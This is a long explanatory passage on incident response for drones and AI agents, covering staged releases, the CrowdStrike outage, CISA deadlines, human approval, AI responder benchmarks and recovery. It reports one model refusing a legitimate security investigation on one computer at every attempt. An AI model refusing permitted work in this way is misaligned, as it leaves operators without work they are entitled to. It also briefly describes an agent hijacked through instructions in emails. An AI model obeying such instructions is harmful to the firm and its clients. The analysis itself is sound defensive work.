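Testing on spare units misses faults that affect only a few machines. The usual remedy is a staged release, which begins with a trial group, the small part of the fleet that receives the change first. If a fix breaks a fraction $q$ of all units, and the units fail independently of each other, a trial group of $n$ shows at least one failure with probability

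$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 drones of one type in service, and a fix would break 0.5% of them. A trial group of 600 then has about a 95% chance of showing the fault. The table gives the trial group size needed for other faults.

| Share of drones the fix breaks | Trial group for a 95% chance of seeing it | Drones broken if all 10,000 receive the fix at once |
|---|---|---|
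| 50% | 5 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 500 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |

For rare faults, the trial group needs about $3/q$ aircraft, so the parcel company with 30 drones can't reliably find them on its own. If it tries the fix on three aircraft, it has a 1.5% chance of seeing the 0.5% fault. Trying the fix on the whole fleet raises that chance to only 14%. The three-aircraft trial is still useful for catching a fault that breaks half the drones, which it would reveal 87.5% of the time. For rarer faults, the company depends on the manufacturer's trial.

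The formula also assumes that the trial group resembles the rest of the fleet. If the fault affects only an old type of radio, and the manufacturer picks 600 new drones because their owners are nearby, the trial can't reveal it. A trial on a warm afternoon also can't reveal a fault that appears only in freezing weather.

Drones also fail for reasons unrelated to the fix. If 0.2% of them would fail during the trial anyway, a group of 600 has a 70% chance of at least one failure even when the fix is perfect. If the manufacturer stops the release only after three failures, the chance of a false alarm drops to 12%, but the chance of catching the 0.5% fault also drops, to 79%. A comparison group of drones without the fix helps staff judge the normal failure rate. Drones that fall silent should count as failures, since a broken drone may be unable to report.

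### When to skip the trial

While 600 drones try the fix, the other 9,400 remain open to attack. Let $a$ be the share of unfixed drones that the attacker hits each hour, $T$ the length of the trial in hours, and $f$ the probability that the fix contains the fault. If a drone broken by the fix is as bad as one hit by the attacker, skipping the trial is justified when

$$a\,T > f\,q\,\bigl[1-(1-q)^n\bigr]$$

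The left side is the share of waiting drones that the attacker hits during the trial. The right side is the average share that the trial saves from a bad fix. The number of waiting drones multiplies both sides, so it cancels out.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the fix has the 0.5% fault, and the trial lasts two hours.

| Waiting drones attacked per hour | Attacked during the trial | Saved from the fault, on average | Better choice |
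|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.9 | 4.5 | Run the trial |
| 0.02% | 3.8 | 4.5 | Run the trial |
| 0.1% | 18.8 | 4.5 | Release to all |

The manufacturer should skip the trial once attacks hit more than about 0.024% of the waiting drones an hour, or roughly two drones an hour across the waiting fleet. If the fault only stops a drone from taking off, while the attack makes it crash at 20 times the cost, the threshold is a twentieth of that rate. If the fault stops the motors in flight, the manufacturer should tolerate more attacks before skipping the trial.

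The formula leaves out what happens after the trial finds a fault. If engineers need 24 hours to correct the fix, the attacker hits another 23 drones at the lowest rate in the table. Releasing the faulty fix would break 47, so the manufacturer should wait. Once this delay is counted, however, the trial saves only 2.3 drones on average, barely more than the 1.9 lost by running it. At the highest rate, the attacker would hit 226 drones during a day's wait. The manufacturer would then do better to release the fix even if it knew about the fault, so there would be no reason to run the trial.

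The calculation changes if the fix has a 1% chance of containing a fault that breaks every drone. Trying the fix on ten drones for ten minutes would almost certainly reveal the fault, which saves 100 drones on average. Even at the highest attack rate in the table, fewer than two of the other drones would come under attack during the trial. The attacker would have to hit about 6% of the fleet per hour for the drones attacked during the trial to outnumber those it saved. A manufacturer that can't wait two hours should therefore still test the fix for ten minutes.

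The operator may also be able to keep the waiting drones on the ground. If the attack works only on drones in flight, the grounded ones are safe and the trial only delays parcels. The hard cases are fleets that can't stop, such as drones that carry blood to hospitals, and attacks that also reach parked machines.

### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack, showed what can happen without a trial group. Falcon's sensor runs deep inside Windows, so an error there can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike updates the sensor's code through new releases, but between releases it sends the sensor small data files with new descriptions of suspicious behaviour.

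According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault dated from a sensor release in February 2024. A new type of description had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests didn't reveal the mismatch because their last field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. The first four descriptions the company sent to customers, in March and April, also had a wildcard there and worked.

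On 19 July the company sent out two more descriptions, one of which required a specific value in field 21. A program called the Content Validator checked the file and passed it, because the program was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. On customers' machines the sensor tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later (*Remediation and Guidance Hub*, 2024). Microsoft estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (*Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). That is an average of about 109,000 devices for each minute before the withdrawal.

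New code for the sensor already went through a staged release, first inside CrowdStrike and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company released the data files without these stages, relying on its March stress test, the Validator and the success of earlier files. But the earlier files didn't use the last field, so their success didn't show that a file using it would work.

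Almost any trial, even one on ten computers, would have caught this fault. The sensor crashed its machine the next time it received a certain kind of routine message from Windows, so $q$ was probably close to 1 among the machines that received the file.

The update was a routine change, although it is sometimes taken for an emergency fix. CrowdStrike says it released the file "as part of regular operations" to gather information on possible new attack techniques. The file went out by a fast route, which exists because attackers change their methods quickly. That is a fair reason to have one, but nothing in the company's account suggests that a delay of a few hours would have done customers much harm, so the case for a trial was strong.

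Withdrawing the file protected machines that came online later, but many already affected crashed each time they started, before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart them on a wired connection, which gave the download a better chance. If that failed, staff had to repair the machine by hand, and might also need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. The company introduced automated repair on 22 July. By 24 July the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its level the week before the update, and by 29 July it was about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation. The central rollback took 78 minutes, but recovery took about ten days because a machine had to be working to receive the rollback.

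Within days, CrowdStrike warned that criminals were exploiting the confusion with a fake sensor update and a fake recovery manual, both of which installed data-stealing programs. A signature matters most in an emergency, because customers desperate for a fix have good reason to try whatever they are sent.

CrowdStrike listed its corrections in August 2024. The tool that builds the sensor now compares the number of fields with the number of values. The sensor now checks the length of the list before reading from it. CrowdStrike made this change on 25 July, and it was due to reach all customers by 9 August. More checks in the Validator were due by 19 August. New descriptions go through their own tests and then to successively larger groups of machines, with a waiting period after each, and customers can choose when and where to install them. The company also hired two outside firms to review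 its code. The length check is perhaps the most valuable of these changes, because it prevents the crash even if a bad file gets past the other safeguards. However, this is the company's own account, and it doesn't show how well the new stages work under pressure.

### Official patching deadlines

Governments have started to demand faster fixes, partly because attackers now use AI. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells US civilian agencies how soon they must deal with a known vulnerability. The deadline depends on four questions:

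- Can outsiders reach the system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Does the attack give total or only partial control of the system?

According to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), by the security vendor Tenable, the answers determine whether an agency must fix a flaw within 3, 14 or 60 days or can wait for the next system upgrade. For the most dangerous flaws, the agency must also investigate whether somebody has already broken in. The earlier directive gave agencies 14 days for most exploited flaws and six months for older ones. Accounts differ on which flaws get the three-day deadline. Tenable says a flaw in the catalogue qualifies if it gives an attacker total control, while Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026)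 says it must meet at least three of the four criteria.

According to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, agencies had to adapt their policies by 7 August 2026, and the deadlines apply from 7 December. CISA can also set a short deadline for a particular flaw. In *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported such an order on Tuesday, 27 October, for flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites.

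*US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that agencies can meet the deadline by patching the vulnerable system, disabling it or taking it off the internet. According to Tenable, taking a system off the internet can also move it to a longer deadline. This encourages agencies to contain the problem first and then fix it at a pace that allows testing, which suits autonomous systems.

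Whether agencies can meet a three-day deadline is uncertain. At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1% of vulnerabilities had to be fixed that quickly, and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep to three days, Federal News Network reports. Past performance supports his doubts. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes CISA officials citing Verizon's annual data breach report, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days. But those figures cover the whole catalogue, and agencies may do better if they can postpone most of the other work.

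CISA's guidance also divides the three days into steps, which Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises. All times are counted from when CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue. Within two hours, an agency works out which systems the flaw affects. During the rest of the first day, it copies evidence that would be lost at shutdown, installs the patch and, from the sixth hour, begins containment. The agency spends the second day looking for signs of an intruder and the third writing a report. CISA insists on the search because "applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor", according to ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026).

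This timetable is for systems that an intruder may have entered, and it would be far too slow for an agent that is already misbehaving. At 30 calls a minute, the accounting firm's agent would make 10,800 calls in the six hours before containment starts. The deadlines also apply only to identified flaws in particular products, which excludes false satellite signals and a language model's general tendency to follow instructions in emails. The directive doesn't bind the drone company or the accounting firm, although CISA encourages other organizations to follow it.

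For a manufacturer that does follow it, a three-day deadline is no reason to skip a trial group, since a two-hour trial takes up less than 3% of that time. A better reason is CISA's warning that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks that exploit the flaw. Attackers can compare the patched software with the old version to find what the patch repairs, and AI makes that comparison quicker. An attacker could therefore use a trial on customers' drones to find the flaw while 9,400 drones are still waiting for the fix. If that raised the attack rate from 0.01% to 0.1% an hour, the two-hour trial would do more harm than good. The manufacturer can reduce this danger by running the trial on its own drones, so that no copy of the fix leaves the company before the general release.

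## Deciding what a human must approve

The drone manufacturer can wait for a signature before releasing its fix. There is no time to get approval when the parcel drone is 60 seconds from a crane, so its owner approved the hover months earlier. Most responses to an attack fall between these two cases, and for each the operator has to decide whether a person must agree first, may interrupt, or only reads about it later.

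### Approving, watching and reviewing

Requiring a person to approve each action before it runs is the strictest form of supervision, and it is usually too slow to apply to everything. The accounting firm's agent makes 30 tool calls a minute. If an employee needs ten seconds to judge each call, the firm needs five people to keep up with one agent. Approval is practical for a few selected actions, such as sending an attachment to an address the firm has never written to, which may come up a dozen times a day.

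A person who watches with the power to stop lets the system act and interrupts it when something looks wrong. The drone supervisor works this way. This causes no delay on a normal day, but the supervisor has to notice a problem and stop the system before the damage is done. The company's map won't reveal a hijacking, because it shows the hijacked drone on its route. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes attackers who falsify control-room displays so that operators see nothing wrong and don't step in. A supervisor therefore needs at least one source of information that the attacker doesn't control, such as the drone's camera or the mail server's own log.

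In after-the-fact review, someone reads the log of what the system did and corrects its mistakes. That is enough if the agent files an email in the wrong folder. But someone has to review the altered script before the build system publishes the code at minute 40, so reading the log the next morning would be too late.

### How quickly and how well people step in

Most of the evidence on how quickly people take control comes from research on cars that hand control back to a driver. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all done in driving simulators. Takeover time ran from the warning, or from the event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages varied widely. Drivers took 0.87 seconds in an experiment where they had to brake at a red stop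 sign, and 19.8 seconds in one that gave them a 60-second countdown. They were faster in urgent situations, after a sound or vibration, and if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower if they were holding a device or looking at another task. Age made no consistent difference.

People also take longer to respond when they have more time. According to an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers who had 3 seconds to respond took 1.14 seconds on average, and those who had 7 seconds took 3.04. The drone company should therefore time its supervisors in drills that feel urgent, or it will measure how long they take when there is no hurry.

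The company also shouldn't plan around the average. In the countdown experiment the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds, so one driver in 20 would need more than 35 seconds if the times were normally distributed. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individuals may have been much slower than the averages in the meta-analysis. They add that participants knew they were in an experiment, and that the analysis measured how fast drivers took over but not how well.

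Data from real roads show more clearly what happens after a takeover. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips from 364 drivers whose cars could steer and control their speed while the driver watched the road. Removing planned turns, lane changes and stops left 6,206 takeovers. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the shortest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the takeover, on average.

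This shows that the danger can keep growing after a person takes control. It doesn't show that the drivers made things worse, because a closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take hold, and nobody knows what the assistance would have done if the driver had left it on. The drivers could also see the road in front of them, while the drone supervisor has a map with 30 symbols.

Before any of this, the supervisor has to realise that something is wrong. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), 30 student pilots flew a simulated Cessna in three scenarios that falsified navigation data such as distance, heading and speed without setting off an alarm. The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. Beginners took 52 seconds and the most experienced group took 42. All of them appeared to assume at first that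 a radio or navigation instrument had failed, much as the engineers did at the plant hit by Triton. The experienced pilots coped better overall and were more likely to radio for help.

The effect of experience on speed is uncertain because the experience groups had only 7, 14 and 9 members, and the threshold that Durieux and colleagues report for their test doesn't fit a comparison of 30 pilots in three groups. The conditions were also unrealistic. The moving map helped the pilots by continuing to show their true position, because the simulator couldn't falsify it, but they had no air traffic controller to point out that they were off course.

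The students also showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to believe an automated system over other evidence. Less experienced pilots often relied on the GPS even though other instruments contradicted it, and pilots at every level looked for signs that confirmed their first guess. But the study does not show how common automation bias is. A single analyst judged these behaviours with a yes or no, and Durieux and colleagues treat them as ideas for further research.

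### Drone operators and hijacked navigation

People may do better when software warns them and prompts them to check the warning. Researchers at Duke University studied this with drone operators who compare the picture from a drone's camera with its position on the map. If the map shows the drone over a harbour but the camera shows a motorway junction, the position is false.

In one experiment on the RESCHU-SA simulator, 36 people each worked two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. They steered the drones around hazards, counted road intersections in the camera images, and received 15 warnings of a possible hijacking, seven of which were false alarms. They recognised 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms. Twelve participants lost at least one drone. With six drones, participants were about as good at spotting attacks as with three, but their drones took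 more than three times as much damage from hazards. Participants who spent longer checking the warnings were right less often, perhaps because they lingered over the cases they found difficult.

How operators do the check may not matter much. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) found two main strategies and no significant difference between them in correct detection.

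If the parcel drone needed approval from operators like these before it could hover, they would let 22% of the real attacks continue, even if they always answered in time. They would also prevent many needless stops, and how many depends on how rare attacks are. If only 100 warnings in 10,000 are real, the operators would approve 78 justified stops and 1,584 needless ones, while an automatic rule would make all 9,900 needless stops. Requiring approval therefore avoids 8,316 late parcels but lets 22 hijacked drones fly on. That is a bad trade for a drone near a crane, though it may be a good one for a response that is much more disruptive than a hover. The real figures would probably be worse, because nearly half the warnings in the experiment were false, whereas here 99 in 100 would be, and people who see that many false alarms tend to stop looking carefully.

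Operators can also check positions without waiting for a warning. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues) treats the choice of when to check as a game against an attacker who injects false data that is hard to detect. Occasional checks could catch the slow drift that never triggers a residual detector.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of vehicles that one person can handle the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can safely go without attention, and on the interaction time, which is how long the person needs to deal with it:

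$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{T_{\text{neglect}}}{T_{\text{interaction}}} + 1$$

If a drone can fly for 10 minutes without attention and each check takes 2 minutes, the supervisor can check five other drones before returning to the first, or six in total. If an attack cuts the neglect time to 1 minute, the fan-out drops to 1.5. The table shows what this means for the parcel company. The last row assumes a neglect time of 5 minutes for drones that can keep flying on their good sensors.

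| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out | Supervisors for 30 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | 10 min | 2 min | 6 | 5 |
| Attack | 1 min | 2 min | 1.5 | 20 |
| Attack that also makes each check harder | 1 min | 4 min | 1.25 | 24 |
| Attack, with automatic recovery on board | 5 min | 2 min | 3.5 | 9 |

No parcel company will keep 20 supervisors on duty just in case of an attack. It gains more from equipment that lets a drone operate unsupervised for a few minutes, which more than halves the number of people needed during an attack.

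The formula is optimistic because it assumes the drones need attention one after another. False signals that cover a district affect many drones at once, so some must wait while their neglect time runs out. The formula also leaves out the time a supervisor needs to work out what is happening to the next drone. Finally, it assumes the work goes on indefinitely, so it leaves out limits such as battery life, which let one person land only eight hovering drones in the earlier example.

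### A method for choosing between a person and software

*A Method to Choose Between Automation and Human Operators for Recovery Actions* (Van Bossuyt and O'Halloran, 2019) offers a way to make this choice for each action and includes a case study of a pool that cools spent nuclear fuel.

Before step 1, engineers model what the system does and which components do it. They work out which combinations of failures would stop it from working, rank these by probability, and plan sensors that would reveal the failures early. In step 1, they list the worst attacks and narrow the list to the most probable or most worrying. In step 2, they list the recovery actions for each attack and estimate each action's cost and chance of success, once with a human operator and once with automation. Methods from the study of human error help them estimate the operator's chance of success. In step 3, they compare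 the two options on the probability of recovery, the cost of the action and the cost of a successful attack. In step 4, they calculate risks by multiplying costs by probabilities. For each option, they add the risk for a successful recovery to the risk for a failed one, and can then compare the human total with the automated one.

In its simplest form the sum is

$$R = p\,C_{\text{action}} + (1-p)\,C_{\text{attack}}$$

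where $p$ is the probability that the recovery succeeds. This version ignores what a failed attempt itself costs. The lower total is the better choice.

In the drone example, the attack feeds the drone false satellite signals, and the action is stopping to hover. The supervisor needs 85 seconds on average but has 60, so we assume a 10% chance of success. In the accounting firm example, the agent has added a line to a script. An employee can find and delete the line, or software can restore the whole repository from last night's copy, which also erases a day of everyone's work. The dollar figures are invented.

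| Action | Chance of success | Cost of the action | Cost if the attack succeeds | Risk number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover, ordered by the supervisor | 10% | 20 | 100,000 | 90,002 |
| Hover, started by the drone | 95% | 20 | 100,000 | 5,019 |
| Delete the line, by an employee | 90% | 150 | 20,000 | 2,135 |
| Restore the repository, by software | 98% | 3,000 | 20,000 | 3,340 |

The drone should start the hover itself. An employee should repair the script, even though the software is more likely to succeed. But if publishing the altered script would cost the firm more than about 35,000 dollars, the automatic restore has the lower risk number.

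Van Bossuyt and O'Halloran give no probability of an attack because they think nobody can predict it. That is defensible, but the comparison therefore starts from a real attack and leaves out false alarms, the main drawback of automation. The operator can add them. A needless hover costs 20 dollars, so the supervisor becomes the better choice only if the drone makes more than 4,000 of them for every real attack. A needless restore costs 3,000 dollars, which is another reason to leave the script to an employee.

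The two researchers leave combinations of human and automated recovery to future work, but a combination is clearly best for the script. Software could stop the build system from publishing while an employee looks for the line. If the pause costs 30 dollars and raises the employee's chance of success to 99%, the risk number drops to 378.

### Actions to authorise in advance

Small operators may not have the estimates this method needs. They can approximate its results by asking whether a person can decide within the time budget, whether staff can reverse the action, and how much harm the action would do if there was no attack.

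| Action | Time for a person? | Reversible? | Cost if wrong | Who may start it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone hovers | No | Yes | A late parcel | The drone |
| Drone lands at a stored site | Yes for up to eight drones | Yes, once someone collects it | A trip to fetch it | The supervisor, or the drone if its battery reaches a set level |
| Drone cuts its motors and opens its parachute | Rarely | No | Injury to someone below | The supervisor, or the drone if it is already falling |
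| Company keeps parked drones on the ground | Yes | Yes | Late deliveries | Anyone on shift |
| Mail server holds the agent's messages to unfamiliar addresses | No | Yes | A ten-minute delay | The mail server |
| Firm revokes the agent's credentials | Yes, while the mail is on hold | Yes, with some work | A lost afternoon and half-finished jobs | The employee on call |
| Firm restores the repository | Yes, until the build system publishes | Only with a copy of the current state | A day's work | The owner of the repository |
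| Firm permanently deletes messages or files | Yes | No | Lost records and evidence | Two partners together |

An action that is urgent, reversible and minor in its consequences should start without approval. If there is time, a person should approve any action with serious or permanent consequences. Opening the drone's parachute is a difficult case because it may be urgent, permanent and dangerous at once. The company should narrow the trigger until a wrong decision is very unlikely, so the drone may open the parachute without approval only when it is already falling. Changing the design so that this situation comes up less often is better still.

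An authorisation also needs written limits. For the hover, these might set the 10-second trigger and require the drone to alert the supervisor at once, then go to the nearest stored site if it gets no answer within three minutes. The company should review these limits whenever it changes the drone's software, since positions from a new camera program might conflict with the satellite position far more often.

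Each entry in the table needs a deputy and a time limit after which the call moves to the next person, because the only person who may approve an action could be asleep at night. If each person has an 80% chance of answering within two minutes, two people give a 96% chance of an answer and three give just over 99%, though waiting for all three takes six minutes. These percentages assume that people are unavailable for unrelated reasons, which isn't true on a public holiday or during a company event.

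If nobody answers, the safest rule is usually that whoever is on duty may stop the system but may not restart it or do anything permanent. If a trainee stops the agent wrongly, the firm loses an afternoon. The firm should say beforehand that nobody will get into trouble for this, because a trainee who fears blame will keep calling the partners instead of stopping the agent.

The deputy also needs a working login and practice using it. The approval must be sent through a channel outside the system under attack. At the accounting firm, an outsider who controls the agent may be able to send a fake approval from the shared mailbox. An employee who receives an approval from that mailbox should confirm it by calling the partner on a number the firm already has.

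### How well AI systems respond to attacks

An AI system that could investigate and repair a compromised machine would reduce the need for people on call. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how close current models come to this. They attacked ten Linux or Windows cloud computers and saved a copy of each disk. An AI agent received the copy and the security software's alerts, and had to report what had happened and write a repair plan. Only 30 to 40% of the attacker's actions could trigger an alert, so the agent had to find the rest on the disk.

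Security experts split the task into 280 checkpoints, each scored separately for detection and planning. None of the 23 models found everything and planned a complete repair on any computer.

| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% (nine computers) | 65.7% (nine computers) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
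| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

Every model was better at finding problems than at planning repairs. A typical plan stopped the malicious program but didn't replace the stolen passwords, block the attacker's connection or check that the business service still worked. A person approving such a plan should therefore check for missing steps as well as errors in the listed ones.

Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest scores partly because Wang and colleagues left one of the ten computers out of its average. The model refused the task on that computer at every attempt, apparently because its safety rules classified the work as harmful. Scoring that computer as zero would lower its combined score from 72.4% to about 65%, behind several other models. An operator who relies on an AI responder needs a second one, or a person, to take over if it refuses.

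The three AI models that graded the reports were also among those tested. Averaging their scores limits the effect of any favouritism, but the study still measures how AI judges rate written plans, as no agent carried out a repair. However, the models found an average of 59% of the hidden mechanisms that let an attacker return after a restart or clean-up, compared with 2% for conventional scanning.

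*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a different design, which tests repairs on a digital twin before using them. The twin is a working copy of the network with about 33 components. A language model first guesses from the alerts which steps the attacker took. The twin replays those steps, and if the effects differ from those seen on the real network, the model can revise its guess once. The revision raised the share of attack steps identified from 50% to 60% in the easiest of three scenarios and from 76% to 87% in the middle one. In the hardest, the first guess had already identified every step. A planner then decides which component to repair first, a model proposes repairs, and another model turns them into commands. The planner tries these out in the twin and picks the quickest sequence that works.

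| Scenario | Success with the twin | Success of the best other model | Planning with the twin | Planning by the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice attacker | 90% | 72% | 80 min | 29–34 min |
| Experienced attacker | 88% | 67% | 103 min | 71–83 min |
| Expert attacker | 86% | 60% | 107 min | 77–90 min |

The gain over GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranges from 18 to 31 percentage points. But Gao and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if it worked in the twin, where the planner had already tested it. A real network always differs from its copy in some way, so the success rate on a real network could be lower.

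This design takes too long to produce a plan for the first minutes of an attack, which call for something faster, such as AIR's checks, which take a few seconds, or a plain block on the mail server. It suits the repair that follows containment. A person also has time to read the plan then, since five minutes of reading adds about 6% to 80 minutes of planning.

### When approval becomes a formality

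Critics of human approval say that people under pressure approve requests without reading them, and a simple calculation supports their concern. Suppose an employee at the accounting firm gets 60 requests a day and one in 2,000 is harmful. A harmful request then arrives about once a month, and an employee who approves everything unread is right 99.95% of the time, so nobody would notice the problem until the damage was done.

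The firm should stop requiring approval for requests that fail none of the three tests, which is probably most of the 60. The remaining requests should include evidence from outside the agent, for example that the firm has never written to this address before. The firm can also plant a harmful request now and then. If the employee approves half of these, the approval step provides little protection.

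An approver who has only five seconds can't form an independent opinion and will follow whatever recommendation is on the screen. In that case, it is more honest to let the software decide and put the effort into testing it.

Taking people out altogether can slow recovery when the automation fails. Emge argues in *Cognitive Augmentation for Network Defense*, a 2013 US Air Force thesis, that administrators who no longer do a task lose track of the state of their network, so recovery takes much longer. The drone company could have its supervisors land a few drones by hand every week to keep in practice.

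### When attackers trigger the shutdown

The other serious objection is that automatic shutdown gives attackers an easy way to stop the service. Someone who learns that ten seconds of contradictory signals make a drone hover can halt deliveries with a cheap transmitter, without having to steer the drone. Anyone who can email the accounting firm can try to trigger its mail block.

How much this matters depends on what the automatic response costs. At the prices used earlier, an outsider who triggers a ten-minute hold on the agent's mail five times in one day costs the firm 250 dollars. If each email switched off the agent for an afternoon, five of them would cost 40,000 dollars. An attacker gains little by triggering cheap, narrow responses, which is another reason to start with them.

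Requiring a person's approval doesn't remove the problem either, because an attacker can flood that person with alarms. A better safeguard is to limit what the automation may do without approval. Drones that receive contradictory signals should stop automatically, but grounding the whole fleet should require confirmation from a second source, such as a ground station that also detects the false signal. After three automatic stops in an hour, a person should decide whether to close the district to flights or change the rule that triggers the stops.

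The objection is strongest where the service itself keeps people safe, as with the agent that handles a hospital's urgent referrals. The hospital should have staff ready to sort referrals by hand before it lets any software switch the agent off.

### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output. A stop button or similar control must let them halt the system in a safe state, so a button that cut the parcel drone's motors at 60 metres would not comply.

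Under the Act, human oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a person need not approve every action. An automatic hover is compatible with Article 14 if a person can override it. The law is stricter on systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, two qualified people must each confirm a match before anybody acts on it. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a deputy unfamiliar with the controls wouldn't qualify.

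These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems with uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need a safety assessment under other EU laws.

The accounting firm's agent probably isn't high-risk as long as it handles only mail and code, but it could be if the firm used it to screen job applicants. Drones fall under EU aviation law, and the Act leaves future aviation rules to take its oversight requirements into account.

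## Returning the system to service

A system that works again may still be under an attacker's control. After a restart, the accounting firm's agent may answer email normally while an outsider reads the same mailbox with a copied token. A job that the agent scheduled during the attack may also be due to run at the end of the month. Attackers often prefer to leave the service running, because an outage makes people investigate.

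NIST's older recovery guide, SP 800-184, describes an organisation that restores its directory (the system that manages user accounts) while the attacker still holds an account with power over it. The attacker can then carry on as before. An attacker can also keep access through a forgotten administrator account or a management tool installed on every machine. Most targeted attacks in large campaigns use several well-hidden ways back in, so responders who find one still need to look for others.

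Before the main recovery work begins, NIST wants investigators to know roughly what the attacker wanted, or to have an expert confirm that this isn't apparent. They should also be highly confident that they understand how the attacker keeps access, or that the attacker never meant to keep it. Starting sooner can alert the attacker, who may change methods and escape detection. This matters less at the accounting firm, because its attacker already noticed when the client files stopped arriving. The search for the full cause can continue after the restart, and a deadline, such as a threat to destroy data, may force a company to start recovery knowing less.

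### The restart procedure

1. Date the intrusion. Investigators look for the attacker's earliest trace and for the last moment when somebody can show that the system was clean.
2. Choose a known-good baseline, a stored copy that staff have verified to predate the compromise or to be free of it.
3. Rebuild the system from that copy on a clean machine.
4. Issue new credentials and confirm that the old ones fail.
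5. Close the weakness that let the attacker in.
6. Test the rebuilt system, its monitors and its stop control before it can reach anything it might damage.
7. Restart in stages, and loosen the limits one at a time.
8. Have a named person accept the remaining risk in writing. Each stage needs this approval before it starts, and the last signature closes the incident.

The firm issues new credentials after the rebuild, because an attacker still on the old machine could read them as staff typed them in. It revoked the old credentials during containment, but somebody should still try each one to confirm it no longer works, because a password change may not remove an OAuth grant (a standing permission for a program to use an account).

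The drone company can shorten steps 2 to 4 because the false signals did not alter its software. It only has to compare the code on each aircraft with the signed release. A drone that landed where strangers could reach it needs a full rebuild, because somebody may have tampered with it. According to Nelson and colleagues, hardware may also need to be replaced if a highly sophisticated attacker's methods remain partly unknown.

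In the first stage, the agent might draft replies that staff check and send. It could then write to addresses the firm already knows, and finally to anyone. The drone company might start with one aircraft over an empty field. Each stage has to last long enough for staff to notice the attack if it is still happening. If the false signals appeared only on weekday evenings, a good flight on Sunday morning is weak evidence that they have stopped.

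Checking every system is often impractical. NIST's example is a store of switched-off virtual machines, any of which might be infected. It suggests setting up an automatic check to identify affected systems later, and then declaring the recovery over. The drone company could likewise require every spare aircraft to pass a software check when someone next switches it on.

### How far back to go

Suppose the accounting firm copies its code repository every night. A consultant checked the repository on day 0 and found it clean, and that night's copy is safe. The attacker's first trace dates from the end of day 9, before the nightly copy, and the intrusion was equally likely to have happened on any of the nine days. The copy from night $k$ then has a $k/9$ chance of containing the attack, and restoring it loses $9-k$ days of work.

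A lost day costs 3,000 dollars, as before. Restoring the attack costs 60,000, for a second breach and a second recovery.

| Copy restored | Cost of lost work | Chance it contains the attack | Expected cost of restoring the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night 0 | 27,000 | 0% | 0 | 27,000 |
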